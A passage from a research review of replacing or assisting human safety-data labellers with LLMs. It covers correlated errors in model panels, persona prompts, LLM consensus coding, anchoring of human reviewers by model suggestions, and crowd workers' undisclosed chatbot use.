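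The disagreements also had different causes. In the political science tasks, everyone applied a written rule, and much of the disagreement came from unclear texts or rules. A model reads the same text and rule, so it can run into the same difficulty. When people disagree because of their values or experience, the text may show little sign of why. A model might learn from its training data that jokes about religion are divisive, and so predict that people will probably disagree about the invented joke. It would still have to know who the ten readers are to predict which six will object.

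The results on safety data fit this explanation. GPT-4 followed the average judgement in DICES moderately well but could not predict which conversations one racial group would rate as worse than another group would. Amin and colleagues, whose models estimated a group's average so well, separated general skill at the task from sensitivity to differences between groups. They found that people were still more sensitive to these differences than models under some conditions.

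*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a set of prompts of varying harmfulness, each rated by 100 people whose demographic and psychological traits were recorded. Safety models predicted the ratings significantly better when fitted to individuals' judgements instead of the consensus. The limitation may therefore not be permanent, but overcoming it this way requires the individual human labels that are no longer collected when a model replaces the labellers.

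Models are only partly reliable even for finding the contested items. In the study of teachers' messages, when all five models applied a code, people had applied it too in 63% of cases, compared with 12% when only one model did, so agreement among models was a useful guide to what people would accept. But 32% of the codes that people assigned had not been applied by any model. A dataset maker who asked people to review only the codes on which the models disagreed would have missed those readings.

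## Panels of models and simulated personas

Dataset makers who don't want to rely on one model's label can cheaply get more by pooling the answers of several models or by telling a single model to answer as different people. Either method restores a spread of labels for each item, but this addresses the objection to using one model's label only if the spread resembles disagreement among people. Some developers also have models discuss their labels until they agree, as human annotators do in consensus coding.

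### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of models is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose it has k judges whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always err together. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, divided by k²:

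variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

For n judges with unrelated errors, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the panel's effective number of votes:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with ρ = 0.4375 are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.5, or two, independent votes. Adding 23 judges with the same correlation would raise the figure only to 2.2, and it could never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.3, however many judges were added.

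In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, in which 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the human majority. In the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test in which the models picked the better of two chatbot answers gave 1.99.

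The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In the other two language-inference datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% in the main dataset if its models had made mistakes independently.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.02%. At the correlation that Kohli found, the three-model panels behind several safety datasets would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, although the correlation for safety labels could be higher or lower.

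Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

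Part of the shortfall comes from the items, because people also disagree with the majority mostly on contested ones. When Kohli drew ten random human labels per item and applied the same formula, the ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. By that measure, nine people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes, a fairer standard for the panel than nine votes.

These results are strong evidence that models share mistakes, but we can learn little from them about the spread of human opinion. Kohli's method treats a judge that agrees with 45 out of 100 people the same as one that picks a label nobody chose.

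### A panel that varies and a panel that varies as people do

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, kept the minority labels. They gave 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets to 32 newer models from ten companies, and compared the models' labels with the full distribution of human labels. This much larger panel was still worth only about two votes by Kohli's formula.

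They also used two measures that account for human disagreement. The distribution match is the number of randomly chosen human labels that would estimate the human split as accurately as the panel does. In the first section's invented example, 60% of people call the joke unsafe. If 28 of 32 models did so, the panel's estimate would be 87.5%, with a squared error of 0.076. Three randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of 0.24 ÷ 3, or 0.08, so the 32 models would estimate the split for this item about as accurately as three people.

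The diversity score is low if the models all depart from human opinion in the same way, and high if they depart in many different ways. Li and colleagues also express this score as the number of random human labels that would show the same diversity.

A panel of models can be diverse without disagreeing as people do. Suppose half its members label any mention of drugs unsafe and the other half any joke about religion. The two halves depart from human opinion in different ways, which raises the diversity score. But when the panel labels a mild joke about religion that one person in ten finds unsafe, half its members label it unsafe, five times the human share. The diversity measure also ignores how far each model departs from human opinion, so a model can raise the score even if its labels are far from anything people would choose.

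| Test | Diversity measure (in human labels) | Distribution match (in human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference, MNLI | 4.24 | 2.30 |
| Language inference, SNLI | 6.46 | 3.75 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, αNLI | 6.50 | 3.44 |
| Toxic comments, with a different panel of 32 | 2.84 | 1.49 |

On the three language-inference tasks, the 32 judges matched the human distribution about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels would. Li and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise this range only to 2.4 to 4.0.

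The toxicity test is closer to safety labelling. It used 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human ratings, and the panel estimated the split in those ratings about as well as one or two people would. Both scores are lower than for language inference, but the models and the items differed, so we can't conclude that toxicity is harder for models. Li and colleagues also chose equal numbers of comments from five bands of toxicity, so the set may contain more contested comments than a website would.

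Each judge in these tests chose a single label. A panel might do better if its members estimated what percentage of people would choose each label, a method that usually helped individual models.

### Choosing judges that differ

Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and seven judges on all four tests. Each time, they found panels that were both more accurate, measured by agreement with the human majority, and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual models.

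The best replacements changed only one or two panel members, yet raised the diversity measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They also improved the distribution match by 11% to 33%, although this was not a selection criterion. The models removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. The strong models' answers had duplicated one another, so a weaker model with different errors contributed more.

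On toxic comments, replacing two of the five top-scoring judges raised the distribution match from 1.18 human labels to about 1.52, slightly better than the match from all 32 judges together. However, Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. Choosing which models to swap also requires many human labels per item, which may not exist for a new language or type of harm.

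Even the improved panel was less informative than two human annotators. Choosing members well makes a small panel cheaper and somewhat better, but a dataset maker who wants to know how people disagree about a comment would still learn more from asking three people.

### What a persona prompt changes

A persona prompt describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025), in *Personas with Attitudes*, took their personas from Persona Hub, a collection of more than a billion short descriptions that LLMs generated from web pages. One describes a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who has Sunday barbecues with the neighbours. (A few don't describe people at all, and the researchers came across one for a Brazilian spider.)

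A small Mistral model and a small Qwen model labelled 571 posts as toxic or not. Each model did so once with each of 1,000 personas and 1,000 times without a persona. Agreement with the human majority labels varied much more across the runs with personas than across those without. Repeating the labelling 30 more times with each of 90 personas hardly changed their ranking, so the differences between personas were not just random variation.

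The researchers interpret the wider range of scores as greater diversity of opinion. But a persona that merely makes a model worse at the task also widens the range, and most of Mistral's persona runs matched the human majority less closely than its ordinary runs. The same traits also had opposite effects in the two models. Mistral's labels were closest to the majority with appreciative or advice-seeking personas, while Qwen's were closest with critical or sceptical ones. If the personas reproduced the views of real people, we would expect each trait to affect the two models more similarly.

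To test this more directly, Fröhling and colleagues added the word "black" or "conservative" to otherwise neutral descriptions. Earlier research had found that Black annotators rate anti-Black posts as more toxic than White annotators do, and that conservative annotators are less likely to call such posts toxic. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen gave anti-Black posts an average of 4.69 with Black personas and 4.61 with conservative ones. This difference was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but tiny. With Mistral, the averages were 4.51 and 4.58, the opposite of the expected direction.

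A few posts showed much larger effects. For a greeting that used a reclaimed racial slur, Qwen's average rating was 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones. This fits findings on human annotators and suggests that a persona can sometimes bring out a second meaning of a word. But the researchers chose the posts with the largest differences, so these examples can't show how often this happens.

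### Whether personas match the groups they name

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with groups of human annotators who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each of five ratings and measured how close this distribution was to that of the group's ratings. They then added a persona such as "woman" or "Black" and measured again.

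The models included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Personas brought the base models' ratings closer to those of every group. For the instruction-tuned models, which people normally use for labelling, the average effect was close to zero, with gains for some groups and losses for others. On offensiveness, a Black persona moved the models' ratings further from those of Black annotators, equivalent to shifting about 30% of a model's probability one step further away on the five-point scale. A woman persona moved the models' ratings away from women's by about half as much.

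The next table shows why, for instruction-tuned models and offensive comments. All differences are in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How far the group's average differs from everyone's | How far the persona moves the models' average |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

For race, the personas put the groups in the right order but exaggerated the gap between Black annotators and everyone else by about half. For gender, they introduced a difference that hardly existed among the annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona activates a stereotype about what the group finds offensive. These models already tended to overrate offensiveness, so a persona that raised the rating took them further from the ratings of people in general.

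The opposite happened with politeness. Without a persona, the models underrated it, and most personas raised their ratings, which brought them closer to the annotators' ratings. Yet only 5 of the 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction their group differed from the average. The personas had mostly corrected an error that affected the ratings for every group, but a dataset maker who saw only the better match might conclude that they had captured each group's views.

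When the researchers combined the three tasks, every instruction-tuned model prompted without a persona gave labels closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Brown and colleagues, who used broader racial categories, had found no consistent preference. The difference between groups is modest, and each group had only a few annotators per text, so neither study shows how large the bias is in safety labelling.

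In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) asked whether personas disagree with one another as real groups do. Using a large hate speech dataset, they compared five pairs of groups, including men and women, Christians and atheists, and liberals and conservatives. For each pair, they calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on a similar scale to alpha, both between the two groups' majority labels and between a model's labels under the two personas.

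Agreement between real men and women had a kappa of 0.65, but between Llama 3.1's male and female personas it was 0.26, so the model greatly exaggerated the difference. Its Christian and atheist personas agreed no more than chance, although real Christians and atheists also had a kappa of about 0.65. Another model, Nemo, came close to the human figures for every pair except liberals and conservatives, whose personas agreed far less than the real groups.

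When Piot and Parapar compared Nemo's persona labels with the majority label of all annotators, kappa was slightly below zero for all ten personas. The personas disagreed with each other about as often as real groups did, but their labels had almost no relation to what people thought of the comments. This counts against Piot and Parapar's suggestion that Nemo may be the best choice for preserving differences between groups.

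They also tried asking a persona to predict another group's reaction, with prompts such as "You are a man. Would women consider the following comment to be hate speech?" This worked much better for Llama 3.1. When a female persona labelled comments for itself, its labels had a kappa of 0.03 with those of real men, compared with 0.43 when it predicted men's reactions. Nemo's results hardly changed, and Qwen 3's changed inconsistently.

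But Llama's predictions for men and for women agreed with each other at 0.86, while real men and women agreed at 0.65. The setting that best predicted what people would say therefore also removed much of the difference between the two groups, as Piot and Parapar acknowledge. It would suit a dataset maker who wants a better consensus label, but not one who wants to find out where men and women disagree.

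No model reproduced every pattern tested. For example, Black annotators agreed more with everyone else when a comment targeted Black people, while White annotators agreed less with everyone else when a comment targeted White people. Llama 3.1 reproduced the first pattern but not the second. The prompts were deliberately minimal and the three models fairly small, so fuller descriptions or stronger models might do better.

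Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) also used this hate speech dataset and found that demographic personas made models less confident without bringing their labels closer to people's. A less confident model gives more varied answers when it is run repeatedly, and a dataset maker could easily mistake that variety for the views of different groups.

### LLM coders that discuss until they agree

Some systems copy the whole routine of a human coding team. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), two LLM coders separately labelled passages from online maths tutoring, using a codebook of eight codes. If the coders disagreed, they discussed the passage. If they still disagreed after two turns, a third LLM decided.

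In one study, researchers gave LLM coders assertive, empathetic or neutral personalities and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The study covered six small and medium-sized models and more than 77,000 coding decisions. In four of the six models, pairs with different personalities took longer to agree, but the extra discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. In most conditions, a single LLM coder matched the human team's codes at least as well as the consensus did.

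Accuracy here means agreement with codes a human team had already settled on. A minority reading that the team had rejected would count as an error even if it was reasonable, so the study can't show whether the discussions discarded anything worth keeping. But the third coder's decision does leave only one code per passage, and the rejected interpretation remains only in the transcript of the discussion. Borchers and colleagues suggest researchers could use that transcript to improve the codebook.

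Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, examined the arguments more closely. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini decided whether each of 20 codes applied to excerpts from lessons, court cases, interviews and medical abstracts. They discussed conflicting cases for up to three rounds and, when they reached agreement, wrote a new rule for similar cases. They then recoded everything with access to the discussions and new rules.

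The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa above 0.85 for every code. Yet their F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68. The reflexive researchers' warning about shared training applies especially here, because both coders were copies of one model.

The second round of coding was more accurate for codes that had provoked longer discussions and left more conflicts unresolved, and less accurate where the coders had compromised or collaborated more. Kim and Mitchell think that sustained argument about a borderline case clarifies the limits of a code. Accuracy was also higher where the discussions had settled fewer conflicts correctly, so any benefit probably came from the arguments rather than the verdicts. A developer who instructs LLM coders to settle every dispute might therefore lose that benefit.

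This is a correlation across 20 codes, and codes that cause long arguments may differ in other ways. Kim and Mitchell did not assign some pairs of coders to argue and others to compromise, which would be a better test. They also did not track what happened to minority readings, and with only two coders, neither side of a dispute is a minority.

The transcripts suggest that these discussions offer less than human ones. The LLM coders acknowledged each other's points, cited the codebook and often repeated themselves. They seldom asked questions and, unlike human coders, did not draw on personal experience. Two copies of one model have no differences in experience to draw on.

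Leaving out the discussion avoids the pressure to agree. *TACT* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a procedure for analysing large sets of written responses. Three models from different companies apply a codebook without seeing one another's answers. A program makes the majority code final, but the procedure records which model made each decision, so researchers can recover the outvoted code.

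Choudhuri and colleagues also have people code a sample before they see the models' output, so that the models don't influence them. On 256 online discussions about a programming tool, the final codes had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72 against labels that other researchers had assigned independently.

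## People who review a model's suggested labels

Many labelling projects reverse the order used in TACT. In pre-annotation, a model labels each item first, and people then confirm or correct the label. Because a person still approves every label, the dataset looks like a record of human judgement, but it is a less accurate record the more often people would have chosen a different label without the model's suggestion.

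### How a suggestion changes a label

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. A labeller who reads the invented joke about a religious group without a suggested label has to decide whether "safe" or "unsafe" fits better. If the screen already shows "unsafe", they may only ask whether that label is wrong. There is rarely a clear reason to call either label wrong on a contested item, so they keep the suggestion. Another labeller who saw "safe" might keep that label just as sincerely.

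A careful labeller can still be anchored by a model's suggestion, so tests for inattention won't necessarily detect anchoring. People also accept suggestions to save effort or because they trust the source, and the recorded label is the same whatever the reason.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara compared people who saw a model's suggested labels with people who did not. Their 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from two sets of community conversations. In New York, residents had discussed vaccines and support during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Boston, people from marginalised communities had discussed local problems before the 2021 mayoral election. The New York codebook had 20 themes and the Boston one had 41. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing every theme they thought applied.

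The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed under each excerpt as "Suggested tags", a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the answer form. The results below come from the 200 New York excerpts, on which all three kinds of suggestion were tested. Smaller repeats of the experiment used the Boston excerpts or suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1.

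For each excerpt, the researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's labels people had also chosen, and then averaged the shares.

| People who had to choose a label for it to count | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

When labels were combined by the usual majority vote, people who saw suggestions chose about twice as many of GPT-4's labels as people who did not. The increase appeared in all three groups that saw suggestions, so telling people the suggestions came from AI did not prevent it.

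Schroeder and colleagues describe the largest change in the bottom row, from 8% to 38%, as a rise in full agreement among annotators, but their formula measures only the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose. Suppose GPT-4 suggests themes A and B for an excerpt. If five people who don't see the suggestions all choose A and C, the formula gives 50% because it ignores C. If five people who do see the suggestions all choose A and B, it gives 100%, although both groups are unanimous about two themes. Unanimity probably did rise in the experiment, but we can't tell from these percentages by how much.

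The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. The researchers scored the same GPT-4 labels against two references, using F1, which penalises both missed and surplus labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a plain list.

The theme "basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. The unaided majority applied it to 4 excerpts and the assisted majority to 19, and GPT-4's F1 for it rose from 0.36 to 0.81. GPT-4 would get those scores if, for example, it had applied the theme to 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the unaided majority chose and 15 of the 19 that the assisted majority chose. The first F1 would be 2 × 4 ÷ (18 + 4), or 0.36, and the second 2 × 15 ÷ (18 + 19), or 0.81. The change would also affect the findings of any study of vaccine decisions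 that used the labels, because the theme went from the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook to joint second.

Llama's F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The two models' labels matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the majority label of people who had seen no suggestions. Giving half the annotators GPT-4's suggestions and the other half Llama's might therefore still shift everyone's labels in much the same direction.

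GPT-4's suggestions did not save time in the experiment. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted groups also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group. These results suggest that most people accepted the suggestions because they found them convincing, rather than simply clicking through.

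The effect may be larger or smaller in current safety labelling. The annotators were crowd workers with no special knowledge of the communities, and they chose among many overlapping themes. Someone who applies a familiar safety policy with two labels might be harder to sway. The models were also old, and the version of GPT-4 dated from November 2023. A newer model might influence people less, because more of its suggestions would match the labels they would have chosen anyway, or it might influence them more because they trust it more.

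There seems to be no direct replication with safety labels yet. Related evidence comes from content moderation, where people decide which posts a platform should remove. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

### Why agreement rises whichever label the model suggests

If several annotators see the same suggestion and tend to follow it, their labels will agree more, whether or not the suggestion is right. The first section's example, in which ten people labelled four conversations, shows how much this can raise Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose the ten now see a suggestion only for the joke, and most of those who would have chosen a different label follow it.

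| Suggestion for the joke | "Unsafe" votes for the joke (of 10) | Alpha for all four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.50 |
| "Unsafe" | 9 | 0.63 |
| "Safe" | 1 | 0.71 |

Alpha rises with both suggestions, although they are opposites, and it rises more when the suggestion goes against the original majority. A dataset maker who reported either score as a sign of quality would be mistaking agreement for accuracy, an error that reflexive researchers warn against. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that researchers need grounds for thinking the model's understanding of each label is better than people's before they treat higher agreement as a good sign.

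### The case for assistance

Sometimes the model applies a theme more accurately than people do. The New York codebook's example of "basing decisions on data" is a speaker who refuses the vaccine after seeing studies about heart problems. A crowd worker choosing among 20 themes might label that as vaccine hesitancy and never think of data. If so, the unaided majority missed many cases that the suggestions restored. The expert in Liu and colleagues' study saw human coders make the same kind of omission. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with, so their experiment can't show whether 4 or 19 was closer to the codebook's intended meaning.

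Suggestions can also catch simple oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project where people labelled more than 10,000 short texts in several languages for what they reveal about the speaker. A model found examples that annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Omissions like this don't reflect a difference in values, and correcting them doesn't discard a legitimate interpretation.

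People may be worst at rejecting a suggestion when the mistake concerns the meaning of a rule. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted known errors. People caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

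Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so some of the missed errors may have been too hard for people to find even without them. The result still matters for safety labels, because a wrong safety label is more likely to come from misapplying a definition than from a typing error. A reviewer who notices that a model has labelled an empty message "unsafe" may easily miss that it has treated harm-reduction advice as help with drug use.

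Half the participants in the experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Reviewers might be similarly reluctant to change safety labels if a company made them justify every change but not every acceptance. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

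Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more negative attitude to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The labels a review produces can therefore depend on who does it, even when every item has a right answer.

### Experts and coding teams

Expertise may not protect people from anchoring. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four policy experts who analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two of them saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and two did not. The pair with the list mostly grouped or removed the suggested topics instead of adding their own, and finished with 12 topics, compared with 27 for the other pair.

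These totals exaggerate the effect of the list. Working separately, the unassisted experts found 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and they kept all 27 different topics when they combined their lists. The assisted experts found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, and cut the combined 20 topics to 12. Much of the gap between 12 and 27 therefore came from how each pair merged its lists.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, 5 of which were not on GPT-4's list. One of the 5 was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended although it made up only about 6% of the material. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have discussed it.

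In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its suggestions, but by very different amounts. One expert's kappa was 0.29 without suggestions and 0.84 with them, while another's was 0.60 and 0.62.

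Unlike the crowd workers, the experts also worked faster, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96. That average excludes one expert who was often interrupted, and it depends heavily on another who went from 87 words a minute to 330. This second expert was the one whose agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed, so working faster did not always mean deferring more. With four people and different interviews in each condition, the study shows that experts can be anchored but gives only a rough idea of how much.

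Other experts have reported resisting a model's suggestions. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three researchers welcomed the structure an AI proposed for their data but kept their own codes whenever the AI's suggestions conflicted with them. One complained that the AI had picked up literal meanings and missed implicit ones. Their accounts cover only the conflicts they noticed, so anchoring could still have affected the codes they accepted. No group worked without the AI for comparison.

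When people code as a team, a shared AI can pass one person's interpretation on to another. Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoAIcoder* with 32 pairs of beginners, who coded interview transcripts after about 15 minutes of training. The tool was a small language program, not an LLM, and learned its suggestions from codes people had already entered. Some pairs had no AI, some had a separate AI for each person, and the rest shared one, either taking turns or working at the same time.

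| Before the pair's discussion | Cohen's kappa | Different codes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16 | 14.9 |
| A separate AI for each person | 0.16 | 14.0 |
| One shared AI, taking turns | 0.31 | 9.9 |
| One shared AI, at the same time | 0.29 | 10.5 |

The pairs converged when both people drew on the same AI suggestions. When each person had a separate AI, agreement did not change and the number of codes hardly fell. Most labelling projects that use an LLM resemble the shared condition, because every annotator sees output from the same model.

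After the pairs discussed their codes and wrote a joint codebook, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. The pairs without AI went from 14.9 codes to 6.0. Consensus coding therefore removed more variety than the shared AI had, although some of the reduction came from merging codes that meant the same thing. With only eight pairs in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate lasting effect of the AI.

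### When crowd workers use a model unasked

Dataset makers can also get machine-influenced labels without intending to. Crowd workers earn a fixed sum per task and can consult a chatbot without telling anyone, so a supposedly independent human label may be influenced by the chatbot's answer or even copied from it.

The most recent estimate comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which ran a short survey about drones on two crowdsourcing platforms in July and August 2025. It checked whether participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked whether they had used an LLM. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific had used one, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each figure is based on about 50 people, so the true rate for Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is much too large to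 be due to chance.

The suspected LLM answers were also more alike in meaning than the others, a loss of variety that would worry a dataset maker. Asking people not to use AI may help, since none of the 50 people asked on Prolific showed signs of using it. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the answers were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

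These rates are for written answers, and the rate for labelling could be higher or lower. Choosing "safe" or "unsafe" takes so little effort that workers may not bother to use a chatbot. But a worker who does use one enters the label by clicking a button, so a check for pasted text would miss it.

Researchers who notice LLM use don't always act on it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of LLM use, and about one in seven of the 44 had kept some suspect answers in their data without marking them. Undisclosed use also affects studies of anchoring. If some people in a control group privately consult a model, the group's labels will be closer to the model's, and the measured effect of suggestions will be too small.

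### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have people judge before they see the suggestion. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* worked this way, so the model could catch their omissions without influencing their first judgement. *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset about how scientific discoveries build on earlier work, used the same order. In a pilot, expert annotators who consulted an LLM after drafting an answer agreed with one another about as much as those who worked without one. This is mildly reassuring, but the assisted experts used different LLMs, so anchoring would not necessarily have increased their agreement.

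Neither project tested whether the order made a difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. Deciding first takes more work, because people have to do the full task before they get any help, and they can still switch to the AI's answer afterwards. However, if the dataset maker keeps both the first and final answers, anyone can see how often people switched.

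Another approach hides from the reviewer which label came from the model. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which concerns factual claims in hate speech, one expert and an LLM label every item separately. If they disagree, or if the LLM's answers are inconsistent, a second expert chooses between the labels, which are shown in random order without their source. This prevents the second expert from favouring or rejecting a label because it came from the model. Otherwise, no one else reviews the item, so any other reading of it goes unrecorded.

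Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested several remedies. They had an AI check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and showed crowd workers different parts of its output. The key comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Some people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict or reasoning. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

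Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. People who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also relied on the AI too much.

The researchers also showed people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This prevented over-reliance, but people did no better than they did without help, even when the AI was right, and they may have ignored both arguments. Showing several suggestions can therefore protect independent judgement without improving it. That could be acceptable for a contested safety label, where the aim may be to learn what people think.

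It is also easier to supply evidence about facts than about values. A quotation can show that a date is wrong, but no search result will settle whether a joke is harmful. Showing a labeller the relevant policy clause or the meaning of an unfamiliar slur, without a verdict, could still help with slips, ambiguous text and unclear rules while leaving the labeller to judge harm.

The benefit of evidence did not last in the DeepMind study. When the researchers recruited from the same pool of workers again, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate than working unaided.

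## Whether the objection applies to safety labels

Reflexive researchers raised their objection about interviews, which they read to understand what people mean. Safety labels have a narrower purpose, which is to help a developer decide which messages to block, which answers to reward and how many failures to report. Three invented cases show how much that difference matters to each of the four arguments.

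In the first case, a user asks a chatbot how to build a pipe bomb. The second is the first section's joke about a religious group, which six people in ten called unsafe. In the third, a user writes that they can't see the point of going on and asks the chatbot not to give them a helpline number. The chatbot answers warmly, asks what has happened and leaves the number out. In each case, a labeller has to choose "safe" or "unsafe".

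### Argument 1: whether a label can be correct

Agreement can't indicate accuracy if no coding is correct, but the pipe bomb request has a correct label, at least under a policy that bans instructions for explosives. A labeller who believes that all information should be free must still mark it "unsafe", because the task is to apply the rule. Braun and Clarke accept codebook or coding reliability methods for studies whose purpose the researchers fixed in advance, and enforcing a safety policy closely fits that description.

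For this item, the argument gives a developer no reason to prefer a person to a model. Whether to replace the labellers with a model depends on how often each would misapply the rule. If the model advises the labellers instead, its suggestions may correct some mistakes and introduce others, and the developer can count both. A correct label under the policy doesn't prove that the policy is right, but labellers can't settle that question by applying the rule.

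Whether the objection applies to the joke depends on what labellers are asked. In a prescriptive task, such as deciding whether the joke breaks a written rule against demeaning believers, the case is like the pipe bomb but with a vaguer rule. A descriptive task asks for labellers' own opinions, so a model's "unsafe" can't correct the four people who said "safe". The objection is more persuasive here than it was for interviews, because Braun and Clarke had to maintain that two readings of one passage could both be sound, whereas it is uncontroversial that two people can hold different opinions.

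A defender of replacement can answer that even a descriptive task has one correct result, the share of people who object. A developer could use a model to estimate that share without deciding who is right, and Amin and colleagues found that one model estimated women's judgements about as well as a sample of three to five women did. This is a good reply if the developer needs only an average, but it is weaker if the developer also wants to know which items divide people, because models have so far predicted that poorly.

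Mediation is harder to defend for a descriptive task. Apart from slips, people can't be wrong about what offends them, so suggesting an answer corrects few errors and mostly steers them towards that answer.

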